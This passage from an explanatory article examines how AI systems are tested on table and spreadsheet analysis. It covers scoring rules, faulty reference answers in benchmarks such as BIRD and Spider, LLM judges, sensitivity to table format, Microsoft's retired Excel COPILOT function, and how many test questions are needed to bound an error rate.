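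Scoring each kind of question separately avoids the problem, because readers can weight the scores by how often each kind comes up in their own work. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports scores this way. On table questions, nine models scored an average of 24.6 points lower when the question required a comparison than when it was descriptive, and 28.2 points lower when it was analytical. The gaps were similar when the models were given exactly the right pages, so failing to find the pages can't explain them.

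### How scoring rules treat the same slide

Suppose three systems produce the manager's slide of revenue by region and quarter. The first misses the North's coffee and gives its Q1 revenue as 120 instead of 200. The second gets every number right but puts the regions across the top and the quarters down the side. The third has the correct layout but swaps the names of the two regions. Four common scoring rules would give them these scores:

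| Scoring rule | One wrong cell | Transposed | Region names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact result: the same rows and columns as the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Values only: the same numbers, wherever they are | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial credit for each cell, matched by region and quarter | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| All-or-nothing rubric with one criterion per total | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Execution accuracy requires an exact match with the expected result, so it can't distinguish a wrong number from an unexpected layout. The manager did ask for one column per quarter, and a rubric that added layout as a fifth criterion would also fail the transposed slide. The rule that checks only values would pass a slide even if every number were assigned to the wrong region.

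With partial credit, the first slide scores 75%, although its one mistake is to report a 25% fall in the North's revenue as a 25% rise. That score would help a developer see how close the system came. An all-or-nothing rubric, like the one for GDP.xlsx, better shows whether the manager could use the slide.

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. Lageweg and colleagues report that when models had to find the right tables themselves on the English questions in LOCuST, the best scores were 0.62 for selecting data, 0.52 for the numbers themselves, and 0.10 for execution accuracy.

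A rule that compares results can also pass a wrong query by luck. If the question asks only for the North's Q2 revenue, a query that averages instead of summing returns the correct 150, because only one row qualifies. Jin and colleagues changed the data behind six of the 100 BIRD questions they checked so that wrong queries would no longer pass. One question asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 minutes, but no lap in the data was long enough to expose the mistake, so the researchers added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes.

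Comparing the queries themselves can also misjudge answers, because two different queries can both be right. On Spider 1.0, the standard comparison wrongly rejected about 4.8% of predictions and wrongly accepted 3–4%, according to *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022).

### When the reference answer is wrong

All of these rules depend on the reference answer being correct. Jin and colleagues found errors in more than half of the questions they audited, using an AI agent to flag suspicious questions and human experts to make the final decision.

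In both BIRD and the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, about 58% of the faulty questions had a reference query based on a misreading of the data or its structure. Some of these queries had joins that multiplied rows, like the one that doubled the South's revenue when the region had two contacts. Others had simpler mistakes, such as giving longitude and latitude in the wrong order. The researchers also counted ambiguous questions as errors. These made up 30% of the faulty questions in BIRD and 24% in Spider 2.0, and some might have passed a less strict audit.

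After the researchers corrected their 100 BIRD questions, the score of an agent named CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which took it from seventh place to a tie for first. In 12 cases, CHESS went from wrong to right when only the reference query changed. Eleven of its original queries matched the corrected version, so the benchmark had marked correct answers as wrong.

Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. On two of the questions it lost credit for, it had made the same mistake as the people who wrote the reference, counting repeated entries more than once. The rankings before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

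Two audits of BIRD's development set give different error rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 of the 1,534 questions, about 27%. Jin and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 questions drawn at random. The audits evidently differed in what they counted as an error or in how many they found.

Older benchmarks have similar faults. In *LLMSQL*, Pihulski, Charchut and colleagues (2025) ran WikiSQL's reference queries and found that 49.25% returned nothing, mostly because the query's capitalization didn't match the table's. If a test compares a model's results with those of such a query as written, any wrong query that also returns nothing will match.

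Some reference queries also use the wrong operation. For the question of how many people attended when the opponent was the Twins, the reference query counts the matching rows instead of adding up the attendance, which was 23,849. A model that correctly used `SUM` would be marked wrong.

### Judging answers written in sentences

Models usually answer in sentences, while the reference answer is often a single number. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) looked for a reliable way to compare the two.

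Two common measures of text similarity were tried first, and neither could separate right answers from wrong ones. For a question about the population of Dawson City, one measure gave 0.83 to a sentence with the correct figure, 1,375, and 0.81 to a sentence with the wrong figure, 45,000.

Next, they tried Qwen2.5-32B as the judge. They generated 350 answers, half with a deliberately wrong value, and had people check them. The model received each question, the answer and the correct value, and it accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones.

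A judge like this can show that a system is weak, but it is less useful for strong systems. If a system were right 97% of the time, the judge would accept about 93% of its answers, and more than half of the answers it rejected would be correct. Each test answer contained a single value, so these rates may not hold for a whole pivot.

Wolff and Hulsebos then used the judge to score small models on *TQA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of questions over several tables. The original benchmark is multiple-choice, so the correct answer is in the prompt. Without the choices, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on tables of about 8,000 tokens was 30 points lower on averages and 60 points lower on subtractions. Wolff and Hulsebos had also reworded some questions, which could account for part of the difference.

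The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, generally the best of the five models they tested, answering directly.

| Table size in tokens | Lookup | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.6% | 54.5% | 48.5% |
| 2,000 | 69.5% | 37.8% | 39.9% |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| 8,000 | 64.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% |

Lookup accuracy stayed fairly steady as tables grew beyond 2,000 tokens, while accuracy on sums and averages got much worse. The low lookup score on the smallest tables is odd and may be due more to the questions than to the model.

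*TQA-Bench* also counts questions such as which horror movie had the highest budget as lookups. GPT-4o-mini answered 44.6% of these correctly at 4,000 tokens, compared with 68.7% of single-fact questions, so a combined lookup score would also hide this difference.

### Faults that the test itself has to define

Wolff and Hulsebos also tested two small models on damaged tables. When they blanked out a cell needed to answer a question, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sums fell from 16% to 8%. Inserting copies of some rows elsewhere cut it from 41% to 20% on smaller tables. Shuffling the columns did less harm. About half of the models' answers mentioned the missing value, but only 6% to 27% mentioned the duplicates.

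Better models may cope with these faults, though TrustDABench suggests that strong agents also rarely stop when data is missing. The study's findings about testing are more lasting, because someone still has to decide what the right answer is for a damaged table.

The researchers in effect treated missing values as zero, which lowers an average. SQL and pandas skip blanks by default, so a model that did the same could be marked wrong.

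Duplicates are just as unclear. The researchers wanted models to ignore the copies, but two identical rows in a sales table without order numbers could be separate sales. A company testing a system on its own data has to settle such questions first, because the system can't be expected to infer the answers.

### The same questions in 35 versions

Scores also depend on how the table is written out. In *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues gave 14 models about 100 questions from each of ten datasets. They wrote each table in seven formats, including HTML, CSV and JSON. In each format, they used the original structure and four variations, made by swapping rows, swapping columns, transposing the table or adding empty rows. This gave 35 versions of every question, all with the same correct answer.

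No format was best overall, and the choice of format changed any one model's overall score by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some differences on single datasets were much larger. On fact checking, the scores of three Llama models varied by 0.20 to 0.23 between formats.

Averages also don't show how much the answers to a single question varied. For each question, the researchers subtracted a model's lowest score across the versions from its highest. The average difference ranged from 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.51 for Mixtral-8x7B. This measure is harsh because one failure in 35 tries sets the lowest score. A model that got a question right 95% of the time, whatever the version, would have an 83% chance of failing at least once in 35 independent tries.

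These models date from 2024 and could write at most 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. The finding about testing should still apply to newer models. Rankings based on a single version of the tables agreed poorly with one another, and using several versions made them much more consistent. Testing 50 questions in two versions gave about as reliable a ranking as testing 100 questions in one. A company that has only a few questions with known answers can therefore get a more reliable ranking by testing each question with several table layouts.

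### Microsoft's advice to users

For about a year, Microsoft tested a worksheet function named COPILOT that sent a prompt and some cells to a language model and put the reply in the sheet. In *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and for looking up data in the workbook, and to use formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and XLOOKUP instead. In an earlier version of the page, Microsoft warned that the function might return a different result each time it recalculated.

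Microsoft retired Excel's =COPILOT function on September 14, 2026, according to its *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* notes that the function never had a full public launch.

Users now have Copilot's side pane, which can write formulas and build PivotTables with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft's current advice, *What is Copilot in Excel?*, no longer singles out numerical calculations. The change makes sense because the old function had the model produce the number, while the pane can leave the calculation to Excel.

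In its new, broader warning, Microsoft tells users to avoid Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, and to "review, edit, and verify anything Copilot creates" before relying on it. Microsoft doesn't explain on the page how users can verify a result when they don't know the correct value.

### Checks that don't need the answer

One way to check the slide is to compare its totals for each region and quarter, and its grand total, with totals the user adds up from the sales table without the system's help. The Revenue column adds up to 680, with 350 for the North and 330 for the South, and 350 for Q1 and 330 for Q2. If the slide shows 120 for the North in Q1, the North's row and the Q1 column both come out 80 short, which points to the cell where they meet.

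The user has to get the totals from the source. Adding up the slide's own rows and columns doesn't test the numbers, because both always give the same grand total, even when the numbers are wrong. Asking the system for the totals is risky. If it had filtered out coffee before making the slide and used the same filter for the totals, the slide and the totals would both come to 470. Checking totals also misses errors that cancel out within both a row and a column.

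A second check is to pivot the data, unpivot it, and compare the result with the original table. With Product as a second row label, unpivoting gives eight rows, one of them empty, and removing the empty row should leave the seven original revenues with their labels. The original table can't be recovered from the manager's slide, because the slide reduces seven rows to four numbers. The check catches lost rows and gaps that the code has filled with zero. It misses labels that were already wrong in the original table, such as "q2", because they come back unchanged.

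Shuffling the rows of a copy of the table should not change a total either. This check catches code that keeps only the first row for each region and quarter, because the North's Q1 figure would change from 120 to 80 if the coffee row came first. It misses a wrong filter or an average in place of a sum, since neither depends on row order. It also doesn't suit requests whose correct answer depends on row order, such as a running total or the "next row" questions in WikiTableQuestions.

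Finally, the user can ask the same question several times, each time in a new session. Rerunning the saved query isn't enough, because a wrong query will return the same wrong number. If the sessions give different answers, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can misread a question the same way every time. Different models can also share a mistake, as when all four models in LOCuST chose wrong codes for the same 45 questions.

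A wrong answer can pass every check that applies to it. For example, averaging each row's revenue per unit hides most of the rise in the South. Checking totals would not expose this error, reordering the rows would not change the result, and a model that tends to use this method will probably use it again. To find the error, the user has to read the formula or work out one region by hand.

### How many trials are enough

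A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out a high error rate. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4.2% chance of answering 30 independent questions without a mistake. After 30 correct answers, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is therefore still almost 10%. With no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row.

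The same arithmetic applies to parts of a test. The best models passed all 43 questions in Plotly's exam, so their error rate on similar questions could still be about 7%. But only five of the 43 were statistics traps, and a model that passes all five could still have an error rate of 45% on that kind of question.

A test made up mostly of lookups gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on calculations, which matter most for judging analysis. If 80 of 100 questions are lookups, only 20 measure calculation, and a score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between 36% and 81%.

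These figures are valid only if the questions are independent and resemble the work the system will do. Thirty questions about one workbook provide less evidence than 30 independent trials, because many of the answers depend on the same headers, and misreading one can make several answers wrong.
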